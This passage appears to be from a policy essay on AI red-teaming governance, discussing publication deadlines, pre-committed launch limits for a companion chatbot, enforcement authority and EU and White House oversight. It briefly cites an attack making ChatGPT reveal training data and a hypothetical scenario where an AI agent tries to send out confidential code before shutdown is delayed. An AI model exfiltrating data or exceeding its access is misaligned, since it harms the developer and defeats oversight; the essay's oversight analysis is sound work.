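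Defenders of red-teaming can reply that withholding a model is a very high standard, because a company that repairs a fault before release has also changed its plans. The companies in these cases proposed or made various changes. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* itself reports that every exercise revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. Those methods were mainly toxicity scores, human ratings and sets of test questions, so this isn't evidence against HAZOP or STPA. The findings were useful, but outsiders still had to trust that the companies had acted on them.

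Publication can pressure a company to act. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* describes how researchers told OpenAI about a way to make ChatGPT reveal its training data, then published their paper 90 days later. OpenAI made the attack harder only after the paper came out. This single case doesn't prove that publication caused the change, but it supports giving companies a deadline.

Before the search begins, a developer can also commit in writing to delaying the launch if certain results appear. For the companion app, the limit might be that the chatbot discourages users from seeing friends in no more than 0.1% of relevant test conversations. A developer that chooses the limit after seeing the results will be tempted to pick one the app already meets.

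Somebody also needs the authority to enforce the limit. In one loss scenario from Mylius's STPA, a security team detects an AI agent trying to send out confidential code. The team delays shutting the agent down because research managers want to finish an important project and it lacks the power to overrule them. The companion app's safety lead could be in the same position a week before launch, so in the proposed process an executive outside the product team makes the decision.

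Under the EU code, a signatory may release a model only if it has judged the risks acceptable. Otherwise, as CSET explains, it must add safeguards and repeat the assessment until it judges them acceptable. It must also tell the EU's AI Office how it made the decision and whether outside input influenced it. This constrains companies, although each writes its own criteria for what is acceptable. The auditors hired under the White House accord could provide another check by examining a sample of closed hazards, but the dated commitments don't require this.

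The companion app's developer could help the public judge whether the searches made a difference by publishing how many hazards in its log came from each search, how many it fixed, and how many it accepted. It should also publish whether it changed the launch date. If it accepted most of the serious hazards and launched on the original date, the searches probably made little difference.
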